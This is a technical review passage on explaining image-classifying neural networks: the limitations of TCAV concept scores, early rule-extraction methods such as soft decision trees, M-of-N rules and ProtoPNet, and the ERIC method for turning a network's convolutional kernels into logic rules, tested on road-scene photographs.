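Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on drawings of a single bar, where a network had to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. When they changed only a bar's colour, the network's prediction stayed the same. The causal effect of colour was therefore 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

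They repeated the comparison with other colour imbalances and with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. The effect in this table is the change in the output for the first class, where 0 means no effect. A neutral TCAV score is 0.5.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
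| Bars, colour | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Within each group of rows, a larger effect never comes with a lower TCAV score, so the scores carry some information. But they are high even where the effect is small. Worse, the network trained on the 90% version ignored colour and still scored higher than one whose output changed by 0.47.

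Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class made the TCAV score misleading. If the example pictures have the same correlation, a CAV for red will also point towards "horizontal". Counting signs may also have contributed, because a network whose class score rises only slightly for red bars would get a TCAV score of 1 even if its predictions never changed. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and α-TCAV would not help with either.

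Changing a concept in a real photograph is much harder than recolouring a bar. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code. They also gave the network the class and the concept as inputs, so it could generate two images from the same code, one with the concept and one without. The average difference in the classifier's output between the two images was close to the true effect in both groups of images, with 0.59 against 0.58 for the most imbalanced bars and 0.65 against 0.69 for the most imbalanced rooms. A second version changed only the concept in real images, which makes it possible to examine particular mistakes, but its estimates for the same two cases were only 0.30 and 0.35.

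The generator also learns from confounded data, so it may add a car when it is meant to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. Their generator passed both on coloured digits. A failed check suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, though the estimate may still be wrong if both checks pass. The approach also requires concept labels for the generator's training images, which takes far more labelling than TCAV.

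### Concepts that are not one direction

All of these problems can arise even when a concept corresponds to a single direction, and some concepts may not correspond to one. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its training requires it to separate the four classes, but not to group the two striped animals together.

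Suppose a layer has two activations and the classes lie at the corners of a square: zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise every class. But no straight line separates zebras and tigers from lions and cows, because both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0), which would have to lie on both sides of the line. So no CAV for "striped" can separate the striped animals from the others, even though the layer's activations distinguish them.

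Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which may consist of several clusters. Their classifier draws a curved boundary, based on how close an activation is to examples with and without the concept. A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so they replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

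The researchers compared the methods on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate than the linear ones, especially in later layers. They also measured how closely each score correlated with the true share of a class's examples that show the concept, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Data | TCAR correlation | TCAV correlation |
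|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV made some odd mistakes, such as linking yellow wings to American crows and failing to link curves to the digit 2. But this test favours TCAR because it compares scores with how often the concept appears in the class. That is nearly what TCAR measures, while TCAV is supposed to measure how the output responds to the concept. If every zebra photograph contained grass, and the network recognised grass but didn't use it to identify zebras, a perfect TCAR score would be 1. A perfect test of influence would find none, which would lower its correlation with how often the concept appears.

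Regions are thus a better answer to whether a layer encodes a concept, but not to whether the class depends on it.

### The choice of pictures

The probe dataset is the set of pictures that define a concept. Researchers often choose it because it already has the right labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters. They used two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

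For each of 32 concepts that appear in both collections, they trained one CAV per collection and compared the two. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, or an angle of roughly 85 degrees. In the example at the start of this section, a difference of 3.5 degrees was enough to change the score from 1 to 0.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, on average, the CAVs ranked a picture with the concept above a picture without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, where guessing gives 50%. For "rock", the figures were 93% and 83%, but the two CAVs had a similarity of −0.02. Many directions can separate the same concept, and the one a classifier finds depends on what else is in the pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

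This comparison covers directions rather than TCAV scores, so it does not show how often a conclusion would change. Results for two other methods suggest that the change could be large. One explains a class as a weighted sum of concepts. For the network's "hockey arena" class, it chose grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The other method labels each kernel with a concept, and the two collections led to very different labels for 60 of the 123 kernels tested.

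Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks could be using some of these concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" seems to assume that the network first detects the bathtub. They measured how well a simple classifier could learn each concept from a network's activations, using a precision score adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One method explained "bathroom" with a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

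One proposed rule is that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, since a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable one. But a concept that the network barely detects is unlikely to be the main reason for an accurate prediction.

Their other advice is to choose probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible but often difficult, because few large collections have concept labels. It can also conflict with the advice on confounding. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training data, probe images that resemble it will tend to produce entangled CAVs.

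Since the result depends on so many choices, someone with an interest in a particular score may also be able to manipulate it deliberately.

### Both, either, or one without the other

Even if all these problems were solved and TCAV had stable, accurate directions for "stripes" and "grass", its scores for the two concepts would not show how the network combines them.

Let s be the strength of stripes in an image and g the strength of grass, both between 0 and 1. Here are four ways a network might calculate a class score from them:

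| How the class depends on the concepts | Class score | Derivative for stripes | Derivative for grass | TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | s × g | g | s | 1 and 1 |
| Either is enough | s + g − s × g | 1 − g | 1 − s | 1 and 1 |
| It needs stripes without grass | s × (1 − g) | 1 − g | −s | 1 and 0 |
| Stripes count for it and grass against it, separately | s − g | 1 | −1 | 1 and 0 |

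When shown stripes on a bare floor, the first network gives the class a score near 0 and the second gives it a score near 1, but TCAV cannot distinguish the two networks. It also cannot distinguish a network in which grass rules out the class from one in which grass only lowers the class score.

In the Elements experiment, for example, the class "striped triangles" requires both concepts in the same object, but TCAV gave two separate high scores, which would also fit a network that accepts anything striped or triangular. Adding a third concept, "stripes on grass", would not help, because a step along that direction increases both s and g, which raises the class score in both of the first two networks. Telling "both" from "either" requires knowing what the network does when one of the concepts is missing, but a TCAV score measures the effect of a small step from images that already belong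 to the class.

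## How were rules first extracted from convolutional networks?

A rule can state, for example, whether a class needs both stripes and grass or only one of them, which a TCAV score does not show. Writing such rules for a CNN first requires deciding what the symbols stand for, because the network's inputs are pixels and its internal units have no names. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried having them stand for patterns of pixels, single neurons and parts of objects.

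### A tree that imitates the network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, argued that it is very hard to say what one hidden unit does, because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. They therefore used the network to train a decision tree instead of trying to interpret individual units. This is pedagogical extraction in the terminology of the 1990s.

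An ordinary decision tree sends an image either left or right at each node. In the soft version, node i has one weight for every pixel, w_i, and a constant b_i, and sends image x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(x · w_i + b_i)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the weighted sum is 0, the image is equally likely to go left or right, and if it is 2, the image goes right with probability 0.88. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf has a fixed list of class probabilities, and the tree bases its prediction on the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining a single prediction would then involve every node in the tree.

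The tree's training targets combined the true labels with the network's predictions. A prediction carries more information than a label because it can show that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

Frosst and Hinton tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their CNN was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree eight levels deep reached at most 94.45% when it learned from the true labels alone. When it also learned from the network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, about halfway between 94.45% and the CNN's accuracy.

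They did not report fidelity, though it could be measured by comparing the tree and the network on new images. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a meaningful figure is impossible here because the training targets came from the network, but that seems too strong. The two accuracies also put bounds on fidelity. The network is wrong on 0.79% of its test images and the tree on 3.24%. If these are the same images, the two must disagree on between 2.45% (the difference) and 4.03% (the sum), so fidelity lies between 95.97% and 97.55%.

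The tree is harder to read than you might expect from these numbers. A path through eight nodes involves 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights, which a person can view as eight blurry pictures. Some pictures of this kind make sense. For example, one node in a smaller tree only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its weights highlighted the two gaps that must be closed to turn a 3 into an 8. But each weight applies to a fixed pixel, whereas a kernel slides across the image. Fixed weights work for digits that are all centred and about the same size, but objects such as trees or crowds can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no single pattern of pixel weights can represent them.

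Fixed positions are less of a problem when each position has its own meaning. Frosst and Hinton also trained a tree to predict the winner of Connect 4 games from the board, and its first node separated games played at the edges from those played in the centre.

Even a perfectly faithful soft tree would not describe how the network classifies images, because Frosst and Hinton designed the tree to work in a completely different way.

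### One layer at a time

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and Garcez, 2020) instead describes each neuron inside the network by a rule about the neurons that feed into it. In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one cell of one activation map.

They used M-of-N rules, a form that dates from the early 1990s. Such a rule is true if at least M of its N literals are true. "2 of {A, B, C}", for example, is short for

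(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

where ∨ means "or". A 1-of-N rule means "any of these" and an N-of-N rule means "all of these", so the form covers both cases that TCAV confuses and everything in between. It also resembles what a neuron does. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total is high enough, and an M-of-N rule does the same with equal weights and a threshold of M.

The notation is shorter than the rule a reader has to keep in mind, so Odense and Garcez measure complexity by counting the conditions in the expanded version. This count is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. For "2 of {A, B, C}" it is 2 × 3 = 6. They then convert the count to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most complex rule possible for that number of inputs.

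Each literal needs a threshold that divides a neuron's graded response into active and inactive. Odense and Garcez choose the threshold by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from knowing which side of it an example falls on. Suppose a network classifies four images as boots and four as shirts, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the class of an image picked at random. A threshold that separates the boots from the shirts removes the whole bit. If three boots and one shirt fall on one side, and one boot and three shirts on the other, the threshold removes only 0.19 bits.

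For the neuron being explained, the method picks the threshold that gives the most information about the network's predicted class. For each input neuron, it then picks the threshold that gives the most information about whether the neuron being explained is active. In a convolutional layer, it explains only the cell with the highest information gain for each kernel.

The same input neuron can have different thresholds in different rules, so an activation that counts as "active" in one rule may not in another. Chaining the rules from layer to layer would require choosing a single threshold for each neuron. Odense and Garcez tested each layer separately, using the network's real activations as inputs, so their results do not include errors that build up across layers.

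Trying every combination of literals would take far too long. The search therefore sorts the inputs by the size of their weights, negates those with negative weights, and considers only the first N in that order, for every N and M. With n inputs, this leaves roughly n² rules. The search returns the rule with the lowest value of

L = E + βC

where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the network disagree about the neuron, C is the complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts.

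Odense and Garcez illustrate the trade-off with a 25-input neuron in the first layer of a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Penalty for complexity | Best rule | Conditions when expanded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.025 |
| Mild | 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.043 |
| Heavy | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.13 |

The paper prints these errors with percent signs, but they are probably proportions, which would make them 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. It also gives an error of "0.013%" for final-layer rules, while a table lists the accuracy of similar rules as 98.7%, an error of 1.3%.

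The 3-of-4 rule looks like a good compromise, but even a perfect rule for this neuron would explain very little about the prediction. The neuron had the highest information gain of the 784 in its activation map, yet its gain was only 0.015, and identifying one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits.

The main experiment compared layers in three MNIST networks of the same shape, with two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 units and an output layer. In the two networks trained in the usual way, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. The dense layer before it was the hardest to describe, and allowing more complex rules did not solve the problem. Odense and Garcez suspect that many of its inputs individually have too little effect to be included in a rule but have a large effect together.

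The third network first learned to reconstruct images without using labels, and only its output layer learned to classify. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe with rules, but no rule, however complex, was accurate for the output layer. Whether a layer has simple rules therefore depends on both its position and how the network was trained.

For ordinary CNNs, the output-layer results held up on two more datasets:

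| Dataset | Agreement, no penalty | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti Faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Odense and Garcez call the agreement "accuracy", but it measures how often a rule matches the network, so it is closer to fidelity. It is also averaged over separate output units, which makes it look better than fidelity measured on whole images. The unit for "7" should be active for about one digit in ten, so a rule that always predicted "inactive" would agree with the network about 90% of the time. If each of ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong rule.

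Odense and Garcez altered MNIST images so that the CNN misclassified 1,000 of them, and the most complex output-layer rules still classified 376 of these correctly. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks. But the rules had low fidelity to the network on these images, since they disagreed with it on at least 376 of the 1,000.

A better search might find simpler rules for the hidden layers. On small networks, CORELS, a program that finds optimal rule lists, did only slightly better at similar complexity, for example 93.4% against 90.3% on one layer of a network that rates cars. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network with just 25 hidden units, so the question remains open for CNNs. Odense and Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but useful for some of its parts.

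### From dense layers down to pixels

Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, wanted rules that traced the network's output back to the image. They split the network between its convolutional and dense layers and extracted rules from each part.

The first step rounds every activation entering the dense layers to one of a fixed number of levels, such as 100. The output of the dense layers can then change only when an activation changes level, so thresholds on single activations are enough to describe every boundary between classes. An algorithm builds a decision tree that agrees with the rounded network on all the training images, turns each path into a rule, and removes unnecessary conditions and rules. Each remaining condition requires one neuron's activation to be above or below a threshold. A neuron can have several thresholds, so the rules lose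 less information than they would if each neuron were treated as only active or inactive.

On MNIST, the CNN was 99.39% accurate. With 100 levels, the first step produced 1,570 rules with an average of 11.6 conditions. Their fidelity was 98.27% and their accuracy 97.82%, but the rule-set has about 18,000 conditions in total. The rules also sometimes depend on the network, because several can apply to the same image and predict different classes. Bologna and Fossati counted such a case as correct if the network's answer was among the predicted classes.

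The second step explains these rules in terms of pixels. The algorithm treats each dense-layer rule as a yes-or-no problem, whether an image satisfies the rule, and extracts new rules for it from the convolutional layers. These new rules set conditions on the brightness of single pixels. The dense-layer rule that applied to the most images, 2,479 examples of the digit 1, became 157 pixel rules. Three others, picked at random, became 124, 204 and 218. If these four are typical, the full set of 1,570 dense-layer rules would become about 276,000 pixel rules.

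The number grows quickly because each condition is tied to one position. The last pooling step in this network outputs 32 maps of 4 by 4 cells, or 512 neurons. A kernel that detects a curve therefore has 16 neurons, one for each place where the curve might be. If the curve moves to the next cell, a different neuron responds and the old condition may fail. Conditions on pixels can fail after a much smaller shift.

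Townsend and colleagues point out that the two-step method makes predictions only with its dense-layer rules and uses its pixel rules just for explanation, because conditions on single neurons were too complex. A person can picture the pixel rules, but there are too many of them to classify images with, and the dense-layer rules refer to unnamed neurons. ERIC avoids this complexity by using one symbol for a kernel's whole activation map.

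Single-pixel rules can still be informative. Many of the conditions for digits require a pixel to be empty, for example inside the lower loop of an 8 or in the hollow of a 2. Bologna and Fossati tried the method on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, which they shrank to 28 by 28 grey pixels to save time. The first step gave 222 rules with a fidelity of 94.5%. One of the rules for "malignant" became 67 pixel rules, and the 18 they show each cover only three or four training images. They could only guess at the medical meaning of most conditions.

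One group of rules for "benign" was clearer, because it depended on the top left corner of the image. Bologna and Fossati checked the training data and found that many benign photographs had dark corners, perhaps because of how they were taken. A TCAV user would have found this only if they had already thought to test dark corners as a concept.

Later work has used conditions that cover more than one pixel. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, December 2025) uses conditions such as "the patch at this position looks like a cat with at least this probability". The rule-sets were still large, even for MNIST. Each patch also has a fixed position, although a cat can appear at any position, size or angle.

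### Kernels that stand for parts

A whole kernel is a more natural symbol than a neuron, but it may respond to several things. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) give the example of a kernel that responds to both a horse's head and its neck. They developed a post hoc method for separating such mixtures without labelled parts.

The result is a graph in which each node stands for one part pattern within one kernel. The method assumes that a real part keeps roughly the same position relative to other parts. If a kernel responds to a horse's ear, a kernel in a higher layer should respond to the horse's face at a predictable distance from the ear. The method starts at the highest layer and works down. In each activation map, it keeps the peaks whose distances from patterns in the layer above stay stable across images, and treats the others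 as noise. The links between nodes record which patterns occur together and how they are arranged.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a node always marks the same part by measuring how much its distance from landmarks, such as a bird's head and tail, varied between images. For VGG16, the average variation was 0.064 of the image's diagonal, compared with 0.140 for the strongest response of an ordinary kernel. A system built on the nodes and given three labelled heads per category located birds' heads with an average error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best of the ten alternatives.

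These tests evaluate the symbols rather than an explanation. Ngan and colleagues note that the graph does not classify images, so it has no fidelity to measure. The graph is also huge. The VGG16 version has 61,440 nodes, because it allows 20 or 40 patterns for each of 2,048 kernels, and the published picture shows 1% of the nodes.

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced the filter loss, which discourages mixtures during training instead of separating them afterwards. "Filter" is the paper's word for a kernel, and a loss is a penalty that training reduces. The filter loss compares each activation map with a set of templates. For a map of 7 by 7 cells, there are 49 templates with a single peak, one for each cell, and a fiftieth with no peak for images that do not show the kernel's class. The penalty is low if each map clearly fits one template, which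 encourages each kernel to respond to only one class and in only one place per image.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a kernel's most active region in VGG16 overlapped with the labelled part it matched best. Adding the loss raised the average across six kinds of animal from 0.495 to 0.770. Accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39% when each network recognised a single animal, but rose from 89.71% to 91.60% when one network told all six apart.

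This makes kernels easier to name partly by restricting what they can represent. A pattern that repeats across an animal, such as a zebra's stripes, has no single peak, so the loss penalizes it as a texture. The loss also discourages kernels from representing parts that several classes share.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, used networks trained with this loss to explain predictions. For any one image, the dense layers behave like a weighted sum, so the class score is approximately

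y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b

where x₁ is the overall activation of the first kernel, g₁ is its weight for this image, and b is a constant. Because a person has assigned each kernel to a part, the terms give each part's contribution, such as 2.32% from a kernel for the head.

The tree groups images with similar weights. Each training image of the class starts as its own leaf. The algorithm repeatedly merges two groups and finds one set of weights for the new group, leaving out kernels that matter little. Nodes near the top therefore describe common reasons for a prediction, such as the head for a standing bird and the wings for a flying one. An image goes to the node whose weights are most similar to its own, rather than through yes-or-no tests as in an ordinary decision tree. The network therefore has to process the image first.

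VGG16's average accuracy across 30 kinds of animal was 96.7%. The table shows the results at different levels of the tree. The last column shows how well the kernels' estimated contributions match their real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Accuracy | Match with real contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.30 |
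| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 88.6% | 0.52 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | One per training image of the class | 87.8% | 1.00 |

The tree is most accurate with only about five nodes, where it almost matches the network, but this level also explains the network worst because its account of which kernels matter is mostly wrong or incomplete. The account is perfect at the leaves, but only because each leaf copies the weights for one image. Accuracy is lowest at the leaves because the algorithm looks for what images of a class have in common and largely ignores other images.

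### Prototypes inside the network

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) introduced ProtoPNet. It compares pieces of an image with prototypes, which are pieces of training images, and uses only these comparisons to choose a class.

In their main example, the network recognises 200 species of bird and has 10 prototypes for each. The convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of activations. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the distance d between the prototype and each cell, takes the closest cell, and converts the distance into a similarity score:

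similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a very small number. The score is high when d is near zero and approaches zero as d grows. For each class, the last layer then adds up all the scores, with an initial weight of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. With the initial weights, these two prototypes alone would give total scores of 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow.

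Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class and far from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, so that a person can see the matching part of the image. The third adjusts the weights of the last layer.

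*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, explains why many researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable by nature. The last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes come from real images. Fidelity is not an issue because there is no separate explanation that could disagree with the network. But "looks like" means close in the network's activations, and a person may see a different resemblance or none.

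Townsend and colleagues summarise this kind of explanation as wing ∧ beak → bird. This rule simplifies ProtoPNet's calculation, which is a weighted sum. A very good match for the wing can make up for a missing beak, so the network does not strictly require both.

### Where "no trees" fits in

ERIC's rule for streets included the condition "no grass". The earlier methods differ in whether their rules can require something to be absent, and in whether anyone measured the rules' fidelity to the network.

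| Method | What its symbols stand for | Fidelity reported? | Can it express absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft decision tree | A pattern of weights over all pixels | No | Only as a poor match with the pattern |
| M-of-N rules | One neuron | Yes, for each neuron separately | Yes |
| Two-step extraction | One neuron, then one pixel | Yes, 98.27% for digits and 94.5% for skin lesions | Yes |
| Explanatory graph | A part pattern within a kernel | No | No |
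| Part-based tree | A kernel trained to detect one part | No, only accuracy and errors in scores and contributions | No |
| ProtoPNet | A piece of a training image | Not applicable | No |

The part-based tree and ProtoPNet do have negative weights, but these lower a class's score only when something is present, as when trees count against "desert road". A kernel that does not respond has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight. Similarly, a prototype that matches nothing in the image adds almost nothing to any score. The absence of trees can therefore never be a reason for "desert road".

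M-of-N rules and the two-step method can negate a condition, but in the convolutional layers each condition refers to one position, so a rule for "no trees" would need a negated condition for every place where a tree could stand. Parts and prototypes can match anywhere in the image but have no negation. ERIC needed a symbol that stands for a kernel's response anywhere in the image and can be negated.

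## How did Townsend and colleagues turn kernels into a logic program?

ERIC, short for Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions, gives each kernel one symbol that is either true or false for a whole image.

Joe Townsend had already surveyed earlier attempts from a neural-symbolic perspective with Chaton and Monteiro in *Extracting Relational Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* (2020). According to *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), the survey discusses attempts to derive the kind of explanation a person might give, such as recognising a lion by its mane and face. It also covers in detail methods that rank features by importance.

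According to the ERIC paper, which dates this survey to 2019, most methods for CNNs identified features that matter to a class, but relatively few modelled how those features relate to each other.

Rule extraction has become more common since then. In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine deep networks with symbols, 79 of which extract symbolic knowledge from a trained network. But this kind of work levelled off after 2020, while work on designs that build symbols into the network kept growing.

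### Where the rules take over

The user of ERIC first chooses a convolutional layer, which Townsend and colleagues call the logical entry point. The original network runs unchanged up to and including this layer, and a logic program replaces everything after it. A logic program is a list of if-then rules that a computer can run, and anything the rules do not prove counts as false.

In most published examples, the entry point is layer 13, the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The rules then replace the three dense layers, which have about 120 million weights in a standard VGG16 with three classes. They do not explain the 13 convolutional layers, so a rule might show that the network's answer depends on a crowd, but not how the network detects one.

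### From an activation map to true or false

Each kernel in layer 13 outputs an activation map, which max-pooling reduces to 7 by 7 cells. ERIC turns these 49 numbers into one by adding up their absolute values. This total is called the L1 norm:

‖A‖ = |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a₄₉|

VGG16 replaces negative responses with zero, so the L1 norm is the sum of the cells. Townsend and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives more weight to strong peaks, but the L1 norm gave higher fidelity in their preliminary tests.

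ERIC then calculates each kernel's average norm over all n training images and uses this average as the kernel's threshold:

θ = (‖A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ + … + ‖Aₙ‖) / n

The kernel is active for an image if its norm is above θ, and inactive otherwise. Suppose there are four training images and the norms for one kernel are 2, 4, 7 and 11. The average is 6, so the kernel is active for the last two images.

| Image | Norm | Above 6? | Literal that is true |
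|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | ¬K |
| 2 | 4 | No | ¬K |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | K |
| 4 | 11 | Yes | K |

From here on, images 3 and 4 have the same value for this kernel in the rules, although their norms differ by 4. The norms of images 2 and 3 differ by only 3, but these images get opposite values.

The threshold also depends on the other training images. If the norm for image 4 were 27 instead of 11, the average would be 10 and the kernel would become inactive for image 3, even though its response to that image had not changed. A kernel is therefore active when it responds more than it does on average, and an inactive kernel may still have responded to the image. For example, if the kernel stands for grass, an image with some grass can still satisfy "no grass".

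Adding up the cells makes a symbol independent of position, but it also hides how concentrated the response is. A response of 0.2 in all 49 cells gives a norm of 9.8, while a response of 9 in one cell and 0 in the rest gives a norm of 9.

The average is a convenient threshold, but others are possible. NeSyFOLD, for example, also accounts for how much a kernel's norms vary, using a weighted mean and the standard deviation (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

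### Growing a tree and reading off the rules

Once every kernel is either active or inactive, each training image becomes a row of true-or-false values. Layer 13 has 512 kernels, each with two possible conditions (K and ¬K), so there are 1,024 conditions to choose from. The value to predict is the class the network chose for the image, not the true label.

ERIC finds the rules with a decision tree, using an algorithm similar to C4.5, which Quinlan described in 1993. At each node, the algorithm looks for the condition that best separates the classes. C4.5 normally measures this with entropy. Townsend and colleagues used the Gini index instead because it gave slightly higher fidelity in early tests:

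G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of the node's images in each class. G is 0 if all the images belong to one class and rises as the classes become more mixed.

Suppose a node has ten images, five that the network calls "street" and five that it doesn't. G is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The algorithm compares two kernels:

| Kernel | Images where it is active | Images where it is inactive | Average G after the split |
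|---|---|---|---|
| "Crowd" | 4 streets, 0 others | 1 street, 5 others | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17 |
| "Wall" | 3 streets, 2 others | 2 streets, 3 others | 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48 |

Splitting on "crowd" reduces G from 0.5 to 0.17 and splitting on "wall" hardly changes it, so the tree tests "crowd" first. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two groups.

Two settings limit the tree's size. The maximum depth d limits a rule to d + 1 conditions, and α sets the smallest share of a parent node's images that a branch may hold. If α is 0.01, for example, a branch with 4 of its parent's 500 images (0.008) is too small, so the tree stops branching there. If the images at the end of a path belong to several classes, the rule predicts the most common one.

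Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule, and ERIC then simplifies the list. If two rules differ only in whether one kernel is active, that kernel makes no difference, so ERIC removes it:

A ∧ B → C and A ∧ ¬B → C become A → C

This reduces four conditions to one without changing any prediction. ERIC also merges rules with the same conditions but different results, so A → B and A → C become A → B ∧ C. This is useful mainly between convolutional layers, where one combination of kernels can activate several others.

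The last step is to label the symbols. ERIC selects the ten training images with the highest norms for a kernel, and a person chooses a label after looking at them. The labels do not affect the predictions, and Townsend and colleagues argue that they matter less than the fact that different kernels respond to different groups of images. Labelling by eye was still difficult. The ten images may have nothing obvious in common, and two kernels may respond to concepts that look the same to a person, according to Research Outreach's *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (2021), an article that the Fujitsu team approved. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) partly automated this step in a later application to chest X-rays, described in *From explanation to intervention*.

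### Ten tasks with road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs from Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes. They chose scenes because people naturally describe a scene by the things in it. They used five kinds of road scene: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. For each of the ten possible sets of three, they trained a separate VGG16 from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

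For every task, they extracted rules from each of layers 8 to 13 at each depth from 1 to 5. Rules from layer 13 with a depth of 5 were the most accurate on the validation images, which were set aside for choosing settings. The table shows the results for these rules on a separate set of test images.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Difference in points | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
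| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 0.1 | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 | 31 | 167 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 36 | 194 |
| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2% | 81.6% | 8.6 | 31 | 171 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 32 | 176 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 10.1 | 36 | 197 |
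| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | 34 | 185 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 17.2 | 34 | 183 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 21.3 | 33 | 181 |

The most accurate rule-set, for desert roads, forest roads and streets, is also the smallest. It uses 33 different literals, so understanding it means inspecting at most 33 kernels instead of 512. Its 25 rules average about five conditions each.

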